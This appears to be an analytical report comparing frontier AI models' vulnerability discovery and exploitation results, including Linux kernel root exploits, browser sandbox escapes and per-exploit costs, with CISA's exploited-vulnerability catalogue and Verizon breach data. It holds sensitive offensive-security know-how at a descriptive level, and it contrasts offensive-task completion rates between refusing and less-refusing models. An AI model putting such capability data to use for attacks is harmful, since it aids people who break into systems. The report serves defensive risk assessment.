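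The model's severity ratings have looked less reliable as the samples have grown. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed only 62% as high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, then compared ratings for findings that maintainers had also assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of these high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data vendor VulnCheck, also found totals on Anthropic's pages that didn't match one another. A count of findings that only the model has rated "high-severity" is therefore a poor measure of danger.

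In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results are some evidence that it is better, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. There is much less doubt that Mythos is better at exploiting flaws.

### From findings to exploits

Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws the model had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini's team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits, though the test did not include the browser's sandbox.

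In Anthropic's regular test on open-source programs, the number of simple crashes a model caused was a poor guide to whether it could take control of a program. The test starts from about 7,000 places where these programs accept input, and grades the worst crash a model can cause from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of what the program executes. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest tiers, a little more than twice as many, and took full control of ten programs. Extrapolating from the number of simple crashes would have predicted about two tier-3 crashes and no takeovers.

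Mythos Preview exploited some kinds of Linux kernel flaws but not others. It wrote several exploits that gave an ordinary user of the machine full control. It also found flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because the kernel's layers of defence prevented it. In the software that separates cloud customers from each other, it found a memory flaw that would let one customer's virtual machine write into the host's memory, but it couldn't build a working exploit.

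### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's November search produced the largest published count of working exploits. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber, a variant of GPT-6 Astra that it at first offered only to selected security customers. Leong's *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (2026) describes how the system divided the work among agents. Scout agents picked parts of the kernel to examine, and analyst agents read that code for suspicious logic. Triage agents used isolated virtual machines to prove the flaws were real. Exploit agents then tried to exploit each flaw despite modern kernel defences, including address randomisation, and drafted fixes for people to review.

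The system identified and reproduced 1,724 flaws and used 948 of them (55%) to gain root access, which is full control of a Linux machine. OpenAI said the run cost $1.2 million in model usage charges. That is $1,279 per exploit, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), or about $700 per reproduced flaw. The exploits used at least ten previously undescribed techniques, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public.

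OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. According to Forkast, the previous generation, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in August, found more than 400 kernel escalation flaws, so the count roughly doubled with the next generation, in about three months. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two searches may have had different budgets and covered different parts of the kernel.

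The number of flaws a model finds depends on how often it refuses requests as well as on its capability. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced offensive requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. A search with the ordinary model could have found far fewer flaws simply because of refusals.

The 55% is not directly comparable with the kernel rates in ExploitGym, where the best model in May exploited 11%, because the two sets of flaws were chosen differently. ExploitGym gave every model the same 193 flaws, some of which may be impossible to exploit. OpenAI's system chose where to look, and the 1,724 include only flaws it managed to reproduce. If it had also reproduced another 1,724 real flaws that nobody could exploit, its rate would have been 27% with the same 948 exploits.

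Mythos Preview's kernel results show how much the choice of flaws can affect the success rate. Carlini and colleagues gave the model 100 known kernel flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and succeeded on more than half of those, so its rate on the original 100 could be as low as 21%. In ExploitGym, where it could not choose which flaws to attempt, the same model exploited 6% of the kernel flaws, though it also had a two-hour limit.

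The count of 948 matters more for risk than the percentage, because an attacker needs only one exploit that works on the victim's machine. But all 948 are local, so the attacker must already be able to run programs there. They are most dangerous on machines that strangers share, such as cloud servers that run code for many customers. Against an ordinary company, the attacker would first need a stolen password, a deceived employee or another flaw, and that first step may be easy.

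### Simple flaws in well-defended systems

Kernel flaws include logic errors as well as complicated memory errors. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, describes a logic flaw called Copy Fail that had been in all the major Linux distributions since 2017. Xint Code, an AI system from the security company Theori, found it in about an hour from a single prompt. The exploit is a 732-byte script that works on several distributions and doesn't depend on timing. Ranking flaws by the work needed to exploit them, instead of by target, would move Copy Fail from near the top to a much lower place.

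Searches of phones have produced similar cases. In its early results from FrontierCyber, Irregular reports that a model chained several flaws on a mobile device to reach private information it wasn't authorized to see. Irregular does not name the model or the classes of flaw. In a related task it describes, an app without special permissions had to steal a file. Models surveyed the phone's components for one that had the necessary access and might be tricked into using it for the app. A component that can be tricked this way has an access control flaw.

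Later models found more flaws of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol found that a malicious app on several current phone models could read, change or delete other apps' files, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It also found a way for someone with a read-only database account to run commands on the database server. Irregular estimates that this would take an experienced person several days. GPT-5.5 reached this level before Sol, having already found the most severe flaws.

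Irregular then compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra on 226 FrontierCyber challenges. Sol solved 34 and Astra 86. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the solve rates by predicted difficulty, which are some of the most direct evidence on whether difficulty tiers predict AI performance.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
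| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol solved about the same share of challenges in each of the first three tiers. Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on the rest, but solved a larger share of Hard challenges than of Medium ones. That nine-percentage-point gap could be chance if each tier has only a few dozen challenges. Even so, Irregular didn't correctly predict the order of the Medium and Hard tiers for either model. Only the Elite tier was clearly harder for both.

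### When an expert had to step in

Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) give a more cautious account of kernel exploitation in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*. The paper is from October, but its kernel work used Claude Opus 4.6, from the generation before Mythos Preview. With the model's help, the team caused around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, and more than 20 of the underlying flaws have received CVE numbers.

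One flaw caused the kernel to release the same memory twice when two operations overlapped. It had survived more than four years of automatic testing and review. The agent worked out the cause from a confusing crash report in several hours, without human help. But it spent two days trying and failing to get around a kernel defence that stopped the program before an attacker could use the released memory. A human expert then saw that an unrelated part of the networking code could create the delay the exploit needed.

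The agent completed the remaining steps on a hardened system, but the expert also had to steer it towards suitable techniques. It started with public and private exploitation methods that the team had collected. The exploit won $10,000 from Google's kernelCTF programme. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that exploiting complex flaws in a hardened kernel still requires human expertise at critical steps.

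That conclusion fits Opus 4.6, which Carlini and colleagues also found almost unable to build exploits by itself. The conclusion doesn't hold for later models. In an assessment of GPT-6 Astra that Socket describes, experts supervised the model but weren't allowed to suggest research ideas. Astra found new flaws in an operating system and wrote a working privilege-escalation exploit against its hardened kernel within 12 hours. It also built a chain of browser exploits that escaped the sandbox. This took 29 hours on a test build and another 12 on the official release.

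Irregular's assessment of the same model was more modest, with no successful attack reported on a fully hardened target. Its Elite challenges may be harder than the systems in the other assessment, or Astra may have had less time on them. A single kernel success doesn't show how often Astra would fail. Bajaj's example is useful mainly because it shows the kind of step where an agent can get stuck.

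### How long between an easier tier and a harder one?

The dates allow a rough estimate of the delay between finding a class of flaw and exploiting it.

| Easier stage | Harder stage | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a memory flaw in the Linux kernel (o3, 2025) | Writing local kernel exploits unaided (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Up to 12 months |
| Finding many flaws in Firefox (Opus 4.6, by March 2026) | Regularly exploiting its script engine, without the sandbox (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | About a month |
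| Finding a kernel flaw that an attacker can reach over the network (o3, 2025) | Taking over Linux through such a flaw | Mythos Preview had not managed it by April 2026 |

The first date comes from *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, in which Heelan describes using OpenAI's o3 model to find a use-after-free in the kernel's file-sharing code. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so the delay before Mythos Preview's local exploits was at most a year. But if mastery means finding such flaws routinely, one discovery isn't enough, and the delay should be measured from a later date. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that by 2026 Nicholas Carlini had "a bunch" of network-reachable kernel overflows, though he had never found one before using language models. Counting from then would cut the delay to a few months.

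A year would give developers time to harden the software and governments time to decide who should have access to the next model, but a month is too short for most of this. Software makers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details, and users then have to install the fix. An attacker may need only hours. In Irregular's test, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a flaw within five hours of developers adding the fix to their public code, four days before they released the fix to users.

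The delays ranged from one month to twelve, so nobody can predict how much warning defenders will have after the next success at finding flaws. The delays are also measured from announcement dates, and companies have their models before they announce them. But attackers don't get a model on the day its maker describes it. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the models with the strongest exploit results, which gave defenders extra time. That time is limited, since an open model was writing Firefox exploits from published fixes before the end of 2026.

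No comparable delay appears between the vulnerability classes. Anthropic reported authentication bypasses and browser exploits from the same model on the same day. In Semgrep's August test, Mythos still missed most instances of one common kind of permission flaw, months after it had learned to exploit browsers. A forecaster who waited for models to master the "easy" class before worrying about the "hard" one would have worried too late. Scores in FrontierCyber's Easy, Medium and Hard bands also rose together between Sol and Astra, so the rise in the Easy score could not have been used to predict the rise in the Hard one.

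### What an exploit costs

Difficulty tiers might still predict what a capability costs to use, even if they don't predict when it arrives. The available figures partly support this.

| Target | Model | What the model started with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 web flaws of seven types | Claude Sonnet 4 | Source code and a public description | At most $67 per exploit |
| V8 script engine | Mythos Preview | A known flaw and its fix | About $1,400 per flaw fully exploited |
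| Linux kernel, local | Mythos Preview | Known flaws | Under $2,000 for one exploit that chained several |
| Linux kernel, local | GPT-6 Cyber | The whole kernel | $1,279 per exploit, including the search |
| OpenBSD | Mythos Preview | The operating system's code | Under $20,000 for several dozen findings |

The web figure is an upper limit calculated from the study by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in which the best agent exploited 18 of 80 flaws. If the agent had spent its full $5 budget on each of three tries at every flaw, the total would have been $1,200. The V8 figure is the closest comparison because both models started from a published flaw. The V8 exploits cost about 20 times as much, partly because Mythos Preview is a larger and more expensive model. None of these studies reports a separate cost for missing permission checks.

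The OpenBSD figure covers finding vulnerabilities rather than building exploits. The most serious result was a way to crash the machine remotely, and Carlini and colleagues don't report that the other findings led to exploits. They also point out that the successful run cost less than $50, which is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which of a thousand runs would succeed. OpenAI's $1,279 doesn't have this problem because it is the cost of the whole search, including failures, divided by the number of exploits produced.

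A kernel exploit is therefore still more expensive than a web exploit, but a well-funded criminal group can now afford either. The average cost in OpenAI's run was about an eighth of the $10,000 that Bajaj's team received for a single kernel exploit. The larger obstacle is getting access to a model that can do the work and won't refuse. Someone who needs only one exploit can stop at the first that works, which may cost much less than the average if it resembles Copy Fail.

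## Catalogues of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited

An easily developed exploit matters more for risk if it works on the kind of flaw that attackers want to use. Several organisations list flaws that attackers have used, and the best-known list is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Its entries don't cluster at either end of the difficulty ranking. Of the exploited flaws in MITRE's ten highest-ranked classes, injection and memory corruption each account for about a third, and access control for a sixth. The catalogue is decent evidence about which flaws attackers choose, but much weaker evidence about harm, because each flaw gets one entry however many victims there are.

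### How a flaw enters the catalogue

SecurityWeek reports that CISA adds a flaw to its list if it meets three conditions: it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and users can do something about it, such as installing a patch. The evidence can come from security companies, researchers or partners, and CISA's analysts also search public sources every day. CISA says it updates the list within 24 hours of getting the evidence. The security company Cyble reports that CISA removed one entry in 2025 because the evidence was too weak.

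The first condition excludes many of the easiest flaws. A flaw normally gets a CVE identifier only if it is in a product that other people use. The catalogue will therefore never list an administrative page without a login check in a company's in-house application, or a cloud storage folder left open by mistake, however often attackers abuse them.

A typical entry in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* concerns a command injection flaw in devices made by GeoVision. It includes a few sentences describing the flaw and its CWE number. CISA added the entry on 7 May 2025 and gave US federal agencies three weeks to apply the vendor's mitigations or stop using the devices. The field for known use by ransomware groups is marked "Unknown". The entry doesn't record who exploited the flaw, when they started, how many victims there were or what it cost them.

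CISA built the catalogue to help agencies decide what to patch. In *KEVology*, Beardsley, the former head of the CISA section responsible for the catalogue, treats an entry as one signal among several for setting priorities. runZero, which published the analysis, adds that the catalogue is not a list of "the worst vulnerabilities ever". CISA's policy moved in this direction in June, when a directive (CISA, 2026) made a vulnerability's presence in the catalogue one of four factors in how quickly an agency must patch it. The other factors, none of which is vulnerability class, are whether the system is exposed, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives.

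### Which classes attackers exploit

The counts below come from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026), which analysed 182 catalogue entries from June 2024 to June 2025. The last column gives each class's rank in MITRE's general list, which covers all reported flaws, exploited or not.

| Class | Family | Exploited flaws | Rank among exploited flaws | Rank in general list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
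| Operating-system command injection | Injection | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Use-after-free | Memory corruption | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Out-of-bounds write | Memory corruption | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Missing authentication | Access control | 11 | 4 | 21 |
| Unsafe deserialization | Resource control | 11 | 5 | 15 |
| Path traversal | File handling | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Code injection | Injection | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Authentication bypass by another route | Access control | 6 | 8 | Outside the top 25 |
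| Heap overflow | Memory corruption | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Cross-site scripting | Injection | 7 | 10 | 1 |

The 104 flaws consist of 34 injection flaws, 32 memory-corruption flaws, 17 access-control flaws, 11 deserialization flaws and 10 path traversals. If deserialization counts as injection, the injection total rises to 45, or 43%. MITRE's ranking combines the number of flaws in a class with their average severity score, so cross-site scripting, with seven flaws, ranks below two classes that have six each.

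If each entry has one class label, 78 of the 182 entries fall outside the ten classes. Memory corruption could then make up anywhere from 18% of all entries, if none of the 78 were memory flaws, to 60%, if all of them were. The true share is probably somewhat above the minimum. Type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another, ranked second in MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, which covers the previous year. Attackers often use it against browsers. MITRE files it outside its memory-safety category, so any type-confusion flaws among the 78 would add to the 32 memory flaws already counted.

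How often people report a class is a poor guide to how often attackers exploit it. Cross-site scripting leads the general list but ranks tenth among exploited flaws. The next three classes on the general list (SQL injection, cross-site request forgery and missing authorisation) are not in the exploited top ten. Across the nine classes on both lists, the rank correlation is close to zero (about −0.03). Nine classes are too few for a precise estimate, and they are a selected group because each had to be in the exploited top ten. Still, a benchmark with flaws sampled in proportion to published reports would contain a lot of cross-site scripting and very little missing authentication.

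Difficulty doesn't explain the order well either. Cross-site scripting is usually easy and ranks low, while use-after-free is usually hard and ranks second. What the attacker gains seems to explain the order better. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) quotes Sachin Kode of the security company ArmourCode, who argues that attackers favour flaws that let them run code or take over the whole system. Command injection and use-after-free can both allow this, but cross-site scripting normally only lets the attacker run a script in someone else's browser. MITRE lists the value of the outcome as a possible explanation, along with how easy the flaw is to exploit, how easy it is to find with a code scanner, and how easily defenders notice an attack.

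Attackers seem to exploit some access-control flaws more than others. Missing authentication ranks fourth among exploited flaws, while missing authorisation ranks fourth on the general list but is absent from the exploited top ten. An attacker scanning the internet can exploit a missing login check immediately but often needs an account to exploit a missing authorisation check. The permission flaws that Semgrep's models mostly missed are authorisation failures. A tier called "missing permission checks" would therefore combine a class that attackers exploit heavily with one that they seem to exploit less, or at least that defenders catch them exploiting less.

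The order also changes from year to year. In the 2024 ranking, out-of-bounds write came first, missing authentication seventh and SQL injection eighth. Counts by calendar year give a different order. Cyble found that command injection led the 185 additions of 2024 with 14, followed by deserialization with 11 and use-after-free with 10. When a class has about a dozen exploited flaws a year, a few more or fewer can move it several places. Injection and memory corruption both appear near the top much more consistently than individual classes keep their exact ranks.

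### CISA's review and the 41.5% figure

In August 2026 CISA published its Vulnerability Review for the fiscal years 2024 and 2025. *Tips to Address Software Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026) summarises its main finding, which is that most threat activity came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for exposed software with known flaws, and less came from coordinated groups with zero-days. This supports Sanabria's view that criminals do no more work than they must. But the finding is about the amount of activity, and a criminal who scans a million addresses generates far more activity than a spy who breaks into one ministry.

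Press accounts disagree about what the review's most quoted number, 41.5%, measures. Lagonsin writes that 41.5% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue belong to classes once described as "unforgivable", a term MITRE introduced in 2007 for flaws that come from a well-documented mistake and have an obvious attack path and a trivial exploit. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) instead applies the figure to "stubborn" weaknesses, which are classes that have been in MITRE's general top 25 nearly every year since 2019. It separately reports that three of today's ten most common classes would have qualified as unforgivable. *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026) makes the same distinction.

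"Stubborn" is almost certainly right, since two accounts report both results separately, while Lagonsin's version could easily come from merging them. If 41.5% of exploited flaws were unforgivable, that would be direct evidence that attackers rely on trivial exploits, but a class only has to persist to count as stubborn. Use-after-free and out-of-bounds write were both in the top ten of MITRE's general list in 2024 and 2025, so the stubborn group may well include some of the hardest flaws to exploit. The figure shows that software makers keep repeating old mistakes, but it can't be used to estimate how many exploited flaws are easy to exploit.

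The review's findings on vulnerability classes are also hard to reconcile. Gale lists six classes that CISA names as the core drivers of compromise: SQL injection, improper input validation, path traversal, command injection, code injection and missing authentication. None is a memory-corruption class. Yet in its announcement, CISA calls improper input validation and memory-safety flaws the most reliable entry points for attackers. NASCUS, an association of US state credit union supervisors, republished the announcement in *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*. SQL injection is one of CISA's six classes but is not in MITRE's top ten exploited classes.

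Part of the trouble is that the label "improper input validation" could cover most injection flaws and many overflows. Gale reports that it is the most frequent label in the catalogue, and that CISA's own teams found it to be the top attack vector in hands-on security assessments two years running. The assessments are useful because they don't depend on what the catalogue includes. But they use the same broad label, so readers would learn almost nothing from it about whether attackers prefer command injection or buffer overflows.

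### The exploited flaws that CISA doesn't list

The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list. Gale reports that it found evidence of attackers exploiting 884 flaws in 2025, while CISA added 245 to its catalogue that year, about 28% as many. VulnCheck had evidence before CISA for more than 85% of the flaws on both lists. VulnCheck sells this information, and Gale's employer, Oligo, sells software that detects attacks without relying on CVE records, so both benefit if CISA's list looks incomplete, but marketing is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9*, an older statistical study, found that a flaw in CISA's catalogue is almost certainly a real threat but warned that the catalogue may favour recent flaws over older ones that attackers still use.

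The missing flaws could change each class's share of the total. Suppose all 245 additions were also among VulnCheck's 884 and 31% of them were memory corruption, as in MITRE's top ten. If only 10% of the other 639 were memory corruption, its share of VulnCheck's list would be 16%. If half of them were, it would be 45%. MITRE's ranking is therefore good evidence about the flaws CISA confirms, but rather uncertain evidence about exploited flaws in general.

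Even VulnCheck's longer list, with 884 exploited flaws, is a small part of what researchers report. Only 422 of the flaws published in 2025, about 1%, had been exploited, according to BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report*. The other 462 on the list were older. Attackers will probably never use most of the thousands of flaws that AI models are now finding, unless models also make it much easier to turn them into exploits.

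VulnCheck also found that attackers were using about 29% of the exploited flaws it lists on or before the day their CVE records appeared. Attackers began using the other 71% after publication, when they could read a description and often compare the fixed software with the old version. Tests that give the model a known flaw and its fix, as ExploitBench does, therefore resemble the more common situation. Searches for unknown flaws, such as OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, are closer to the 29% of cases where exploitation didn't follow publication.

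### What attackers exploited in 2026

The KEV catalogue grew faster in 2026 than in any of the previous three years. After an initial surge when the catalogue was new, CISA added 187 flaws in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025 (SecurityWeek, 2026). KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions by 27 November, compared with 224 by the same date in 2025. Most of the difference arose after July, as CISA added 152 flaws from August to 27 November, compared with 72 in the same period of 2025.

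AI may explain the jump, since the strongest models for finding and exploiting flaws appeared between April and November, but CISA could also be getting better evidence. The June directive may also have made it easier to add a flaw, because a listing no longer decides the patching deadline by itself. KBY Technologies points out that a slowdown in additions might reflect a change in how CISA works, and the same is true of an increase.

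*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found little sign in the third quarter that attackers were using AI to exploit flaws on a large scale. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked described AI as part of an operation, and people still chose the targets and goals. The true share may be higher, because some AI use leaves no trace. Still, the finding suggests that the mix of vulnerability classes exploited in 2026 continued to reflect mostly what human attackers found worthwhile.

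Rapid7 also tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity in that quarter, and 34 of them needed neither a login nor any action by a user. A kernel privilege escalation normally requires some access to the machine, and a browser exploit requires the victim to open a page. With few exceptions, then, these flaws from the top of the difficulty ranking must have been among the other nine, at most about a fifth of the total. The 34 could still include memory corruption in firewalls and other equipment that accepts connections from strangers.

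The vendor counts suggest the same thing. Google, Apple and Linux, whose entries mostly concern browsers, phones and kernels, had 29 of the 324 additions in 2026 (9%). Even if all 14 Windows entries were kernel flaws, the total would be 43 (13%). Four companies known for network and remote-access products (Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti and Citrix) had 45 (14%), up from 26 of 224 (12%) in 2025. Cisco's count rose from 7 to 22. Ten vendors account for only 39% of the 2026 additions and the other 61% are spread over 113 vendors, so an attacker has many ordinary products to choose from before needing a browser exploit.

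Three flaws added to CISA's catalogue in August differ widely. SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an SQL injection in Metabase, a data-analysis product, that let strangers become administrators and steal data, and that attackers had used as a zero-day. It also describes a use-after-free in a Windows driver that gives an attacker full control of the machine, and a memory-handling flaw that can take a Cisco firewall offline. CISA gave agencies until 14 August to fix the Metabase and Cisco flaws and until 25 August to fix the Windows one, presumably because an attacker must already have access to the machine to exploit it. The Windows flaw would rank first by difficulty, but the SQL injection was more urgent for an organisation with an exposed Metabase server.

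Speed matters for defenders whatever the vulnerability class. Rapid7 found an average of three days between the disclosure of a high-severity flaw and its exploitation, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked started within a week. Newer flaws also make up a growing share of additions to the catalogue. By KBY Technologies' count, 71% of the 2026 additions have a CVE number from the same year. The 2025 share was about 62%, since 94 of that year's 245 additions were flaws disclosed in 2024 or earlier. Models that can turn a fix into an exploit within hours would further shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation.

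### Ransomware groups and spies

The ransomware flags are the catalogue's only direct information about attackers' purposes. Lagonsin reports that roughly one in five entries in the whole catalogue has been linked to ransomware. The share is lower among recent additions. KBY Technologies counts 28 of the 324 additions in 2026 (8.6%) and 29 of the 224 in the same part of 2025 (12.9%).

The apparent fall could easily shrink, because CISA often adds the flag long after it adds the entry. In its review of 2025, Cyble counted 24 flagged flaws among that year's 245 additions. By the end of November 2026, KBY Technologies had found 29 among the first 224 of those, so CISA must have added at least five flags in the meantime. Briefly's *Questions Raised Over CISA's Silent Ransomware Updates in KEV Catalog* quotes the security researcher Glenn Thorpe, who complains that CISA makes these changes without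 an announcement, as "just a field change in a JSON file."

Each entry has a class label and a ransomware flag, so anyone can count the flags by class. The count for a single year would be weak evidence. With 28 flags, a class responsible for a tenth of ransomware exploitation would have about three, so one late change would noticeably alter its share. Ransomware groups may also have used flaws marked "Unknown". The older entries would give larger numbers, but they would describe an earlier generation of products and attackers.

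An official advisory on the Akira ransomware group gives a better idea of how criminals combine vulnerability classes. In a November 2025 update that NASCUS republished, CISA and its partners report that the group gets into networks through exposed network devices and backup servers, using authentication bypass, cross-site scripting, buffer overflows and password guessing. Authentication bypass and cross-site scripting are usually considered easy and buffer overflows harder, but the group treats all three as alternative ways into the same kinds of systems.

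The Akira group uses malware that exploits drivers with known flaws, a method called "bring your own vulnerable driver". Because drivers run inside the kernel, an old flawed driver can give attackers much of what a kernel exploit would. A test that measures only whether a model can write a new kernel exploit would miss this method.

Spies also use known flaws, so attackers do not divide neatly into criminals who use easy flaws and states that use zero-days. Rapid7 linked 15 known flaws to six attackers or clusters in the third quarter of 2026, and Pogorelec's examples include groups connected to Russia and Pakistan and a toolkit connected to North Korea. The targets included government, defence, energy and finance.

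States seem to have more reason than criminal gangs to pay for difficult exploits. In November 2025, CISA added an out-of-bounds write in Samsung phones to the catalogue. A flaw like this is valuable to someone who wants to read a particular person's messages, but much less useful to a gang that wants to lock a company's files. States can also make hard targets easier by stealing information about them. In October 2025, CISA warned that a state-linked attacker had taken source code and vulnerability information from F5, which makes network equipment. That material would make flaws of any class much easier to find.

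### Why a count of entries is a poor measure of harm

Counting entries gives the Samsung flaw the same weight as a command injection in a widely used server. Suppose attackers used ten phone flaws against 20 people each and ten server flaws against 2,000 organisations each. The phone flaws would make up half of the entries but account for only about 1% of the victims. Victim counts are also an imperfect measure, because one of the 20 people could be a head of state. VulnCheck's list of the 50 most routinely targeted flaws, released with its 2025 figures, reflects how often attackers try each flaw, though attempts don't always succeed.

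Detection also distorts the counts. MITRE notes that attacks involving authentication or authorisation can be hard to detect unless the monitoring tools have information about how the application should work. A request that abuses a missing permission check looks like any other request, while a failed memory exploit often causes a crash that leaves evidence. This would make the catalogue undercount the easy classes. But a careful intelligence service that uses a browser exploit on a few people is also unlikely to be noticed. That would make the catalogue undercount the hardest classes too, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

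MITRE's severity ranking has a further problem as a measure of harm. It uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which "reflects theoretical severity, not real-world impact", according to CISA's review as quoted by Gale. A class can therefore rank higher because its flaws could be very damaging, even if the actual attacks did little damage.

Some attacks combine several classes of flaw, but the catalogue lists each flaw separately. A copy of the catalogue, *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)*, includes a buffer overflow in Cisco firewalls that lets an attacker run code, and notes that the attacker could chain it with a missing authorisation check in the same product. The missing check is an easy flaw, but it lets attackers without an account reach the overflow and run code. According to Help Net Security, CISA's review warns that many exploited vulnerabilities span several categories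 and advises developers to prioritise weaknesses that attackers use together.

A model's separate evaluation scores for access control and memory corruption could therefore understate what it can do with both. A model that reliably finds missing access checks but only occasionally exploits an overflow might still break into a firewall that has both flaws.

### Would the catalogue show a shift to harder flaws?

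CISA describes its review as a baseline from before AI-enabled discovery became widespread. Its mix of vulnerability classes depends partly on how hard exploits used to be to develop, so the mix may change now that models have made some difficult exploits much easier to develop. The catalogue could still show whether memory corruption's share of exploited vulnerabilities rises.

Only a large change would show up in a single year's figures. Memory corruption made up 32 of the 104 flaws (31%) in MITRE's top ten. In another sample of the same size, the share would have to reach about 44% for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The larger number of additions in 2026 makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive, but that won't help if CISA's sources or labels have also changed. The number of exploited browser and kernel flaws could therefore rise for a year or more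 before the class counts clearly showed it.

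## Breach, ransomware and loss records

Breach investigations and insurance claims count victims, which the KEV catalogue does not, and claims also record the cost of each attack. These records show how often attackers get in through software flaws and what an attack tends to cost, but hardly any of them name the class of flaw. Anyone who wants the losses due to missing login checks, for example, has to piece them together from individual cases.

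### How 22,000 breaches began

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the US telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations contributed cases, including police forces, insurers and firms hired to investigate break-ins. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorised is confirmed to have obtained data, so an attack that only takes a website offline doesn't count.

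Excluding employees' mistakes and misuse of access, 31% of the breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% the year before. Phishing accounted for 16% and stolen or weak credentials for 13%. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this was the first time in the study's 19-year history that credentials did not rank first.

Credentials' share fell from 22% to 13% partly because Verizon now has a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker talks someone into handing over access, often by phone. Without the new category, credentials would have been at 16%, still well behind exploits. But these shares cover only the first step that investigators could identify. Attackers used credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method Verizon tracks at all stages. Many attacks that start with a software flaw therefore probably still need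 a password later.

The sample also changed, because Verizon added contributors and expanded its bulk collection of cases from large extortion and espionage campaigns, many of which exploit one flaw against hundreds of organisations. The previous edition covered about 12,000 breaches, and this one covers about 10,000 more. If exploits still began 20% of cases from the old sources, they would need to have begun 44% of the extra cases to account for the whole rise. That is plausible for cases gathered from mass campaigns. The mix of victims also affects the overall share, since Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts the exploit share at 38% in manufacturing and 20% in healthcare.

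### Verizon's explanation: too much to patch

Verizon attributes the rise mainly to slow patching. The more than 13,000 organisations in the data had fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws found in their systems in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Organisations had more to fix, with the median number of flaws from CISA's KEV catalogue rising from 11 to 16 per organisation. In a separate set of scanning records, the number of cases (roughly, one flaw on one machine) grew from 296 million to 527 million in a year, although the number of organisations hardly changed. Organisations fixed 30% more cases before CISA listed the flaw, but these early fixes fell from 17% to 12% of the total. After four weeks, 35% of cases were still open, up from 27% the year before. In every year from 2022 to 2025, between 60% and 70% were still open after the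 first week, and Verizon suggests this may be close to the limit of how fast organisations can patch.

Slower patching is a reasonable explanation for exploits becoming more common, but the evidence for it is indirect. The two trends happened together, and Verizon doesn't show that the organisations that patched slowly were the ones attackers broke into. Slow patching also can't explain attacks that happened before a patch existed.

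The 31% is better used as a baseline for measuring AI's effect. The breach data end in October 2025, before the models that write browser and kernel exploits appeared, and Help Net Security points out that the data predate the surge in AI vulnerability research. Readers of Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), could easily conclude that AI caused the rise, because it puts the 31% next to a claim that AI is speeding up attacks "from months to hours".

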